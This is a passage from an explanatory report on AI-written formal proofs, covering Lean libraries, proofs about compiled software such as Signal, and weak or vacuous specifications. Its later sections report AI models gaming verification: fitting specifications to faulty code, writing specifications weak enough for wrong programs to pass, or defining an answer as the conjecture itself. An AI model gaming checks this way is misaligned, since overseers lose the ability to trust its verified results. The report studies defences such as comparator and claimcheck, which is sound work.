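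Martin Dvořák, another Lean user, proposed allowing only new theorems about Mathlib's existing definitions. Nobody would then have to review new definitions, but Loreaux replied that such a library couldn't get very far. It also wouldn't supply the missing definitions that had led Buzzard to consider the idea.

### What the community built by late 2026

Parts of the Lean community soon built libraries for AI-written work. The most ambitious is Tau Ceti, which launched in July 2026, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative support it.

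AI agents write all the mathematics in Tau Ceti, but the library requires more than true theorems. People write and review the roadmaps that determine what it should contain. They also write the AI reviewers' instructions, which cover correctness, duplication, generality and documentation. The reviewers must check for definitions that don't match their intended meaning and theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. In early December 2026, contributors were still starting these reviews by hand because the project had stopped them from starting automatically.

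Tau Ceti's developers don't claim that this makes a definition trustworthy. They call AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, and hope to build confidence in them through faster human audits and by proving more mathematics that uses them. The audits matter even if thousands of later theorems pass, as the example of the impossible condition shows.

*Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive whose admission standard is deliberately set between Mathlib's and mere correctness. It accepts finished projects by people or AI, runs linters on them, and uses a language model to judge whether each is suitable and significant. By late November 2026 it contained 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, more than seven times Mathlib's size a year earlier. The projects are mostly independent, so two of them can define the same idea differently. *Lean Pool* presents the archive as a formal counterpart to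 the mathematical literature, which also contains competing definitions.

Other projects have come closer to the original proposal. The unsorry project automatically merges AI-written proofs once the kernel has checked them, with no human judging whether they are correct. AINTLIB, a number theory library that AI agents maintain, describes its standards as "deliberately relaxed" and allows unfinished proofs.

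Palomar is a registry that Morrison launched for mathematics verified in Lean. *Palomar*, on the blog What's new, explains that people need help even after someone publishes a Lean proof, because they have to confirm that it compiles, adds no hidden axioms, and has a formal statement that means what the author claims.

### Loosening or a second gate

These projects have less strict requirements for contributions than Mathlib does, but they don't loosen Mathlib's own, because their output would still need a maintainer's approval to enter Mathlib. Tau Ceti's developers have also promised not to push its contents into Mathlib. A mathematician who needs only a true theorem can use a library with lighter review, while someone designing a theory for others can rely on Mathlib.

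The kernel also holds proofs in Lean Pool, the stricter of the new libraries, to the same logical rules as proofs in Mathlib. The two libraries differ in whether people have read the definitions and judged the design. A clumsy proof of a correctly stated theorem is still valid, so this division is more sensible than an advisory check on software, which may let a known error reach users.

The division could amount to a looser standard in practice if people stopped paying attention to it. A researcher might import a definition from an AI-written library and assume that somebody had reviewed it as carefully as a Mathlib definition. So many projects might also come to depend on the larger libraries that Mathlib's standard would no longer govern most formal mathematics, even if its maintainers never lowered it. Researchers can avoid the first problem by checking the projects' published rules,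 but those rules can't prevent the second.

For now, the separation protects Mathlib's reviewers from most of the AI-written mathematics. Mathlib's contributors may take material from Tau Ceti, but they have to select and improve it, then submit it for ordinary review. This material therefore reaches the review queue only as fast as people choose to prepare it.

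## AI-written proofs for existing software

Mathlib's reviewers care how a proof is written because other people will build on it. Hardly anyone will build on a proof that a file reader never crashes, so that proof can be long, ugly and repetitive as long as it is valid. Existing software therefore suits AI that writes proofs in bulk. Two projects used AI this way in the autumn of 2026, and they are the strongest evidence so far that strict checking can keep up with growing AI output.

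### From fuzz tests to theorems

The first came from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small function that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library.

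Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem about all of them:

for every input x under 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x.

Exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code to catch mistakes. If a test includes assertions about the result, the theorem covers those too. Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in a few weeks.

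Starting from fuzz tests kept the human work small. Kleppmann and de Moura both expect writing specifications to become the main job left for people, but here the fuzz tests' writers had already done much of it. "Don't crash" is also a requirement for almost any program, like the rules of Rust's borrow checker. The theorems still don't rule out logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

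OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved a stronger kind of theorem, that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. Few programs have a published standard, so such proofs would be harder to repeat across 123 libraries.

### When a proof attempt fails

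Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, a proof checker that works on the same principle as Lean. When Rocq rejected a proof, the error could be in either the proof or the program.

A hypothetical program reads a number n from the first byte of its input, then copies n bytes into a 16-byte buffer. A proof that the program never crashes has to show that n is at most 16 whenever the copying starts. If Claude's proof fails, an earlier part of the program may already reject larger numbers, and the proof may have failed only because it didn't carry that fact forward. Claude then has to prove a lemma that carries it forward and try again. If nothing in the program limits n, no proof exists because the claim is false. An input whose first byte is 17 will make the program write past the end of the buffer. Claude can patch the program to reject numbers above 16, recompile it and resume the proof.

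The two kinds of failure can look alike at first, because in both the checker only reports that a step remains unproved. An input that crashes the program shows that no proof exists, but until someone finds such an input, the AI may spend a long time looking for a proof.

According to OpenNET, the loop exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The loop ended for 239 entry points, although De Millo and colleagues had predicted in 1979 that a programmer with an automatic verifier would keep resubmitting forever. Claude failed to prove some other entry points, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

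Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies to the patched version. Users run the old version until the library's maintainers accept and release the patch. Hundreds of patches would add to maintainers' queues, which Project Glasswing has already overloaded. A patch with a proof should be easier to accept than a bare bug report, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the patched library does everything it did before.

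### What the loop costs

The proofs are far longer than the code they verify. cJSON is a small library for reading JSON data, and its 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof. That is roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4 when all 8,700 lines of its C code are counted.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because Claude worked on compiled programs. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof for the whole project, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, cJSON's proof would cover about 19,000 instructions, far more than 391 lines of C normally produce. Much of the proof therefore probably concerns the start-up code and standard library routines included in the compiled program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a figure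 of a billion lines of Rocq for the same project, perhaps because it includes work left out of the final proofs.

If two programs contain the same routine, such as one for comparing text, a suitably general proof about that routine can serve both. The second program should then need less new proof than the first, provided both were compiled in the same way.

Kleppmann puts the work of verifying seL4 at about half a working day per line of C. At that rate, a specialist would have needed around 200 working days for cJSON's 391 lines, though seL4's proof establishes far more than the absence of crashes.

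With AI, most of the expense moves to computing, and it depends on how often attempts succeed. If each attempt at a lemma costs a and succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the expected cost of proving the lemma is

a / p.

Suppose each attempt to prove a lemma costs 50 cents and one in ten succeeds. The proof then costs $5 on average. A new model that doubles the success rate at the same price per attempt lowers the average to $2.50, and halving the price as well lowers it to $1.25. Better models can therefore make proofs much cheaper even when the price of running them stays the same.

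This calculation doesn't apply to false claims, which no attempt can prove, so the loop needs a limit. If each attempt at a true claim has a one in ten chance of success, a gate that stops after 20 attempts will reject about 12% of such claims. Raising the limit to 44 cuts this to 1% but more than doubles the money wasted on each false claim. In practice attempts aren't independent, since a model that makes a mistake about a program is likely to repeat it, so extra attempts help less than this.

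### From a modelled machine to a real one

Each theorem describes a program running on a mathematical model of a computer. EconoTimes lists the main simplifications: the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux, and all its library code is built into one file. Most computers and phones use other processors, so few people run the programs in exactly the form the proofs cover.

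Two security companies were already working on this problem for x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes their project, which began in mid-September. By the end of October they had a model of x86 programs in Lean and a proof covering every run of a small program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

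The x86 version is considerably harder. Before a simple C program reaches its own first line, it runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the RISC-V version. Some of the difference comes from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which chooses a fast routine to suit the processor. Every jump in a routine adds a path the proof has to cover, and on the processor the team used, glibc's routine for comparing two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The RISC-V routine, from a simpler library, has 14 instructions and four jumps.

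The result holds only under narrow conditions. For instance, it assumes one particular model of processor and allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before the programmer's own code begins. But it took about six weeks, so the choice of RISC-V looks more like a convenient starting point than a permanent limitation.

Leip also points out that people have to trust the checker and the model of the processor, but the work of checking these is done once and can be shared across many proofs. Each new program gives reviewers only its own statement to read. If a thousand programs use the same model, an expert who spends a month checking it adds only about ten minutes of review time per program.

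### Signal's encryption at the machine-code level

The theorems about fuzz tests were fairly simple. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code worked on more demanding ones for the software library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Five people worked with AI agents for four weeks. DeepMind estimates that such tasks used to take teams of experts years (Schock, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*).

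In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a person guides one agent in writing the specification in Lean and approves the result. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, using a formal description of the instructions in 64-bit ARM chips, the kind in most phones. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so an agent can't succeed by proving an easier statement.

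The proofs cover Signal's handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a secret key, and its Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. The agents proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. They also proved post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes private again after a theft, once the devices have exchanged fresh keys. The other proven properties are authentication, which stops an attacker from posing as one of the two people, and the secrecy of the handshake.

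Some of these are symbolic proofs, which treat the basic cryptography as perfect. The attacker can copy, delay or replace messages but can't decrypt them without the key. Symbolic proofs are useful for finding mistakes in how a protocol combines its parts, but they wouldn't reveal a weakness in the cipher. The project also includes computational proofs, which usually limit an attacker's chance of success by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

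Accounts of the project's size differ. The description attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million lines of proof, while Schock gives over six million. The technical report by Chaudhuri and colleagues gives the most exact figure, about 6.5 million lines.

More important for a human reviewer, it also reports that the proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That is far less to read than the proof, but still three times the length of seL4's C code. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 260 hours. Five people working full-time for four weeks have about 800 hours, so the team could do this once but not for every change, although the processor description should rarely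 need rereading.

DeepMind tested the specification by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Schock reports that in both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. The test was small, but it shows that the specification was strict enough to exclude at least some real mistakes. A proof of insecurity is also much more useful to an engineer than a failed proof, because it shows that the code has a real flaw, while a failed proof may only mean that the system couldn't find a proof.

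The agents verified only part of the library's code, without modifying it. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a test program for conversations between two people. Mistakes in other parts of the library, or in the app built on it, could still expose messages.

### A memory bug beneath a verified zlib

Both projects' proofs are about machine code, which makes them much longer. A bug found in spring 2026 shows the benefit of this approach.

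Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. The main theorem covers any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a blogger then had a Claude agent attack the verified program. The blogger first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't stop looking for bugs because the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent, unaware of the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe code bases it had analysed.

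The agent did find two problems outside the proofs. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes in size. Without checking the number, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. Numbers in a 64-bit computer wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes

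(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23 → 23.

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them. This is the same kind of mistake as storing the length of a 256-character run in one byte, but an attacker might be able to exploit it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to that point.

Lean-zip's theorem remained true because it describes the program as written in Lean and assumes the runtime is correct. A no-crash theorem about the compiled program would have included the runtime's instructions, and the proof would have failed at that addition. Proofs about machine code therefore leave fewer places for such bugs, although a mistake in the model of the processor or of Linux could still hide one.

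### Whole repositories in the Vero benchmark

Anthropic and Theorem could set aside a library that Claude failed to verify, but a gate has to accept or reject whatever people submit. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks is closer to that situation. For *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) collected 43 multi-module software projects and rewrote them in Lean. Thirty came from popular Python libraries and 13 from projects that already had formal proofs.

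Each project lists functions and the statements they must satisfy. In a banking example, one statement is that every new account starts with a balance of zero. The benchmark has 743 functions and 2,705 statements. In the main test, an AI agent has to write all the functions and prove all the statements. In an easier version, it receives working code and only has to write the proofs.

The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects in the main test. Every agent failed on the same ten projects in both versions, and the best agent proved no statements in the hardest ones. Newer models may do better than the ones Ye and colleagues tested.

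Projects have 63 statements on average, and an agent must prove every statement to complete a project. If an agent had a 99% chance of proving each statement independently, it would complete a project of that size only about 53% of the time. A strict gate is equally demanding, because it can't admit a program with even one unproved requirement. But the failures were concentrated in statements that linked several modules or needed a body of supporting theory. Agents needed to build a set of lemmas that many proofs could use, but they tended to work on each statement separately.

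When agents wrote the code as well as the proofs, they sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification and was easier to verify. That is sensible unless the complicated version was chosen for speed. On harder projects, however, agents rewrote a function and broke existing proofs elsewhere.

Ye and colleagues also had to allow for their own mistakes, so an agent could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that people had missed when reviewing everything by hand. A working gate could offer the same option, so that an author whose correct program keeps failing might be able to prove that the rule is at fault.

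### An answer for every change

Verifying one version of a program is a finite project, but a gate has to verify every new version, quickly enough that people will wait for it. There seem to be no published measurements of how long AI provers take to return a result after ordinary edits to a large program, or of what each result costs. This missing data is the largest gap in the case for optimism.

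The best evidence on edits is still the verified zlib library, whose proof Lean rechecked after each speed improvement. Edits can also break proofs, as they did in Vero, and Amazon's engineers once waited up to 14 days for repairs to human-written proofs.

Machine-code proofs may be especially sensitive to edits. Changing one line of C can lead the compiler to use different registers or move all the code that follows. The new program may behave almost identically, but a proof that mentions particular registers and addresses will no longer apply. More of the proof can be reused if its lemmas describe what a routine does rather than exactly where its instructions are. A compiler update could break every proof even if the source code stays the same.

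If repair time is proportional to the share of a proof that breaks, and the whole proof takes four weeks, as the work on Signal did, then an edit that broke 1% of the proof would need nearly seven hours of repair, and one that broke 10% would need almost three days. Repairs may well be faster, because the agents would already know how the original proof worked. But this rough estimate would have to be 40 times too high for the smaller edit to be checked in ten minutes, the time Amazon reached for its own checks.

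More computers would help with the volume of changes, since a company can run another prover more easily than it can train another reviewer. They would help less when changes affect one another. Suppose a program copies a list of at most 10 items into a space for 24. One developer raises the limit on the list to 20, and another reduces the space to 16. Each change is safe alone, but together they let the program write 20 items into a space for 16. The gate has to check the combined program, even if it has approved each change separately. If every combination needed a seven-hour repair and the repairs had to run one after another, only three or four changes a day could get through, however many computers the company owned.

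Some teams avoid most of this work by proving things about a simplified model of their program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He asked an AI model to formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does verification work, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. It also makes a poor gate, because if a developer changes the code but not the simplified model, the proof will still pass.

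The developers of Monad, a blockchain, closed that gap for one part of their system. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* explains that they began by modelling a rule about account balances in Rocq before anyone had written the code, and found a flaw in the design within weeks. Later they proved that the C++ function behaves exactly as the model does. If a change makes the function depart from the model, that proof will fail, as long as the team reruns it on the current code.

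A slow prover could still work as a strict gate if it blocked releases instead of individual changes. Developers would merge their work after ordinary tests, and the agents would repair the proof overnight, much as Intel's engineers reran some of their proofs every night. Users would still receive only verified code, and one repair could cover a whole day of edits. But when a proof failed, the team would have to find which of the day's changes broke it. The proof could also fail just before a launch, when Coverity's customers were least willing to accept new errors.

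## Verified programs with weak specifications

A team whose proof fails just before a launch can weaken the specification until the proof goes through. The gate looks as strict as before, because the checker still runs, applies the same rules and blocks anything unproved, but passing it now establishes less about the program. A specification can also be too weak without any deadline pressure, if its writer left something out.

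Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use the example of a program that should sort a list. Its specification requires only that the output be in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

An empty list has no items in the wrong order, so a program that always returns one meets this specification, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does.

The obvious repair is to require that the output contain the same values as the input. That still lets a program turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2], so the specification has to count:

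for every value v, v appears as often in the output as in the input.

Together, the two conditions allow only one output for any list of numbers, but they can allow several when the items are records. A program that sorts customers by surname may put two Smiths in either order, and someone has to know whether that order matters to users.

Experts can miss such gaps even when judging the specification itself. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. It did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty list satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Automated tests exposed the gap, and across the whole set of specifications they revealed three mislabelled and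 two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

A specification can also be too weak because it covers too few inputs. Its preconditions state which inputs are allowed, and its postconditions state what the output must be. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines an AI-written specification for a program that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The postcondition covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would pass. The precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the program handles correctly.

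If no input satisfies a specification's precondition, every program passes verification. Tolmach and Klaus give a mathematical example. An AI had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formalised claim has no counterexample, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

### What *Verified but Vacuous* measured

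A specification is vacuous if it rules nothing out. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways AI-driven verification can fail. The verifier may reject the program, the proof may have no connection to the separate specification, or the specification may not capture what the user wanted.

They tested two systems in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes programs in Dafny and a tool translates them into Python or Rust. One was their reproduction of an earlier research system, and the other was their own system, VCG, which divides planning, specifying, coding and proving among seven AI agents.

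To judge whether a proof was connected to the specification, they used a simple automatic check. A program passed if at least one of its postconditions named a function or condition defined in the specification file. The reproduced system gave these results on three sets of Python problems:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
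| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the naming check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 99.1% is the share of HumanEval attempts that Dafny accepted, not the share with vacuous specifications. About 98% of the accepted programs failed the naming check, but failing it doesn't make a specification vacuous. For example, the postcondition "the result is twice x" is meaningful but names nothing in another file. A postcondition can also pass the check by naming a condition that is always true.

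Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. Most of them worked, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, but Dafny had proved only general facts about them, such as that they finish.

The prompt probably explains much of this. Vempaty and colleagues copied its example from the earlier system, and the example had no postcondition, only a list of expected results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes those results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The experiment therefore shows that an acceptance rate can be close to 100% when the verifier has almost nothing to check, but it doesn't measure how often Claude would write an empty specification when asked for a full one.

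VCG rejects any component that fails the naming check. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) on the MBPP-Rust benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on part of the VeriContest benchmark. Weak specifications may be the cause, but mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain the failures.

On VeriContest, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification, which include running the postcondition on right and wrong answers. A working program can therefore have a specification that a faulty program would also satisfy. A gate using that specification might accept a later change that broke the program. All these results come from a single model.

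### Incomplete specifications

Completely empty specifications seem to be less common when a system prompts for postconditions. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs written by older models, such as GPT-4o, and accepted by Verus, a verifier for Rust. Only 104 (1.5%) had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that is always true.

But 23.6% failed checks on particular inputs and outputs, and only 42.3% passed every check, including a comparison with a reference specification. In one task, the program had to return a shortest list from a collection. The specification required the right length but did not require that the list come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

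The 42.3% figure may be too pessimistic, since a comparison can fail just because Verus didn't find a proof that the two specifications agree. Wang and colleagues also found likely defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious reference specifications they reviewed.

Choosing a tool by its acceptance rate can also mean getting more empty specifications. With GPT-4o, 77.0% of AutoVerus's programs passed the verifier, compared with 73.4% for a rival system, StarVerus. However, 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions were empty because they were always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

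An AI that sees the code while writing the specification can also fit the specification to the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program that might be wrong. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes copied its mistake into the specification or wrote a specification weak enough for the program to pass. More advanced prompts didn't fully prevent this.

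### Less scrutiny for each proof

Keles argues that the growing volume of verified software makes weak specifications harder to catch. Keles estimates that AI may have multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand. When verified projects were rare, people assumed that the theorems proved about seL4 and the CompCert compiler were substantial because the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other experts reviewed the work and built on it, and the systems still had bugs.

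Keles's numbers are guesses, but the argument depends only on verified software growing faster than the supply of people who can judge it. If a thousand times as many projects share the same reviewers, each gets a thousandth of the attention. Easier proofs also remove a sign that a theorem is worth proving. Hardly anyone would have put 20 person-years into proving something trivial about seL4, so the effort suggested that the theorem mattered. An agent can prove a trivial theorem with little effort, and the program's owner can still call it verified.

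Keles is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to name the properties they proved and the assumptions they made, instead of calling whole programs "formally verified". The Signal and 123-library teams did this, and they expected experts to read their announcements closely. A small supplier that has proved only a weak theorem and faces a deadline has less reason to be so precise.

Outsiders still find mistakes in specifications. In February 2026 Cryspen, which develops a verified cryptography library, wrote that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, two of them in the mathematical specification of an encryption method. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, and few verified programs will attract such a determined critic.

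Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Before verifying a queue that several parts of a program share, for example, someone has to decide whether items must come out in order, whether memory can run out and which steps must run without interruption. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, so it benefits if customers believe specifications are the hard part.

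In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original statements. In another, researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying algorithm. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code.

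### How much people still have to read

Optimists reply that specifications are shorter than code. Kleppmann argues that writing a specification is easier than writing a proof by hand, but AI now writes the proof. For a reviewer, the relevant comparison is between writing the specification and reading the code.

Amazon's early specification for its authorization engine had 1,100 lines, 40% as many as the finished implementation. If a line of specification takes as long to read as a line of code, reading only the specification saves 60% of the reading time. A 2.5-fold rise in the volume of code would cancel that saving. If volume rose tenfold, specifications would have to be a tenth as long as the code for reading them to take no longer than reading all the code did before the rise.

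Much software has no specification apart from its implementation, as Keles argued in an earlier post. Someone would have to write one, and a complete specification for a program full of special cases might be nearly as long as the code.

People save far more time when many programs share a specification. The two conditions for sorting apply to every routine that sorts numbers, so people need to review them only once. The same is true of the processor models that machine-code proofs share. Published standards offer similar savings, and Lahiri describes an AI system that produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats. Sharing helps least with ordinary business software, because rules such as a company's own pricing rarely have many implementations.

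Lahiri adds that one well-chosen rule about a data structure, such as "the list is always in order", can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions. But an operation that empties the list also satisfies this rule, so people still need to specify what some operations must do.

General properties such as crash freedom need no new specification for each program, so once experts have checked the shared definitions, there is almost no work left for people to do. A gate that checks only these properties keeps up with growing AI output partly because it checks so little. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list would pass because it never crashes.

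### Tests for specifications

Tools can also check a specification for gaps before anyone relies on it. The simplest method is to test it on example inputs and outputs. The specification that requires only an ordered output accepts the wrong output [] for the input [3, 1, 2], which reveals the gap. Revealing the gap in the version that ignores repeats requires an example with a repeated value, so somebody has to think of including one.

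*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests specifications against examples from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors try to break one another's solutions with awkward inputs. For each of 581 problems, a specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Specifications from the best model tested passed every test on 77.8% of the problems.

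Another model, GPT-5.3 Codex, approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications it had written when prompted to judge them. It could often solve problems it had specified incorrectly, writing working Python for 153 of 187 such problems.

Tests can also miss errors in specifications. Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to good specifications, each altering what the specification required, and their tests caught 82%. One change the tests missed removed the rule that a number N must be above zero. Every invalid input in the tests also broke another rule, so the weakened specification still rejected them all.

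Claimcheck, Amster and colleagues' tool, uses two AI models instead of test cases. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and the other compares the translation with the requirement. Hiding the requirement keeps the first model from reading sorting into a specification that requires only an ordered list. In a test on short Dafny specifications, Dafny had accepted programs with all 182 of the faulty ones. Claimcheck flagged 94.5% of these and wrongly disputed about 8% of the good ones.

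Suppose 100 of 1,000 specifications are faulty, and people read only those that claimcheck disputes. They would read about 170 specifications and miss five or six of the faulty ones. This gate would be looser than one where people read every specification carefully, but it might still be stricter than one where tired reviewers skim all 1,000.

The assumed fault rate is reasonable for AI benchmarks, since Amster and colleagues cite one whose creators found about a tenth of its specifications too weak. The tool may not be as accurate on real software, because the specifications in the test were short enough to read in one go. Separating the translator from the judge may also matter less as models improve. The strongest judge Amster and colleagues tried did about as well when it read the requirement and the specification together, with some guidance on what to look for.

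A tool can also give the user an easier question to answer. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several versions of a program and looks for inputs on which they disagree. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, it might show the user the inputs [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2]. The user only has to mark the output as right or wrong, or the case as undefined. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

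This shortens each decision but leaves it with the user, because only the user knows what they want. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that a better programming language can't settle whether a specification suits its purpose, because that usually depends on the world outside the program.

### Lean's comparator

An AI might also prove a different theorem from the one people asked for, or add an assumption that makes the proof easy. Comparator, a tool for Lean, prevents both. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for high-risk cases and advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as if they might be deliberately misleading.

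A person first writes the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file, and the AI submits a separate file with the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* documentation, the comparator tool processes the AI's file in a sandbox, where the file can't tamper with the trusted one. Comparator then checks that the theorem and the definitions it depends on are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. It can also run a second, independently written kernel in case the first has a bug.

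With comparator, people need to read only the trusted file and the definitions it uses, even for a proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. But comparator can't strengthen a weak theorem. If the trusted file requires only that a program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

People have more to check when the trusted file leaves a definition for the AI to fill in. Suppose the AI must supply an answer A and prove that a conjecture is true exactly when A is. The person who set the task wants A to be "true" or "false", but the AI can define A as the conjecture itself. The proof is then immediate, and comparator accepts it. Reservoir warns that such answers always need another check, possibly by a person.

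Keeping the theorem in its own file also makes it easier to notice when someone weakens it, because they have to edit that file. A team can require a second person to approve the change, but that approval is ordinary code review, so it too can become less careful as reviewers get used to approving changes.
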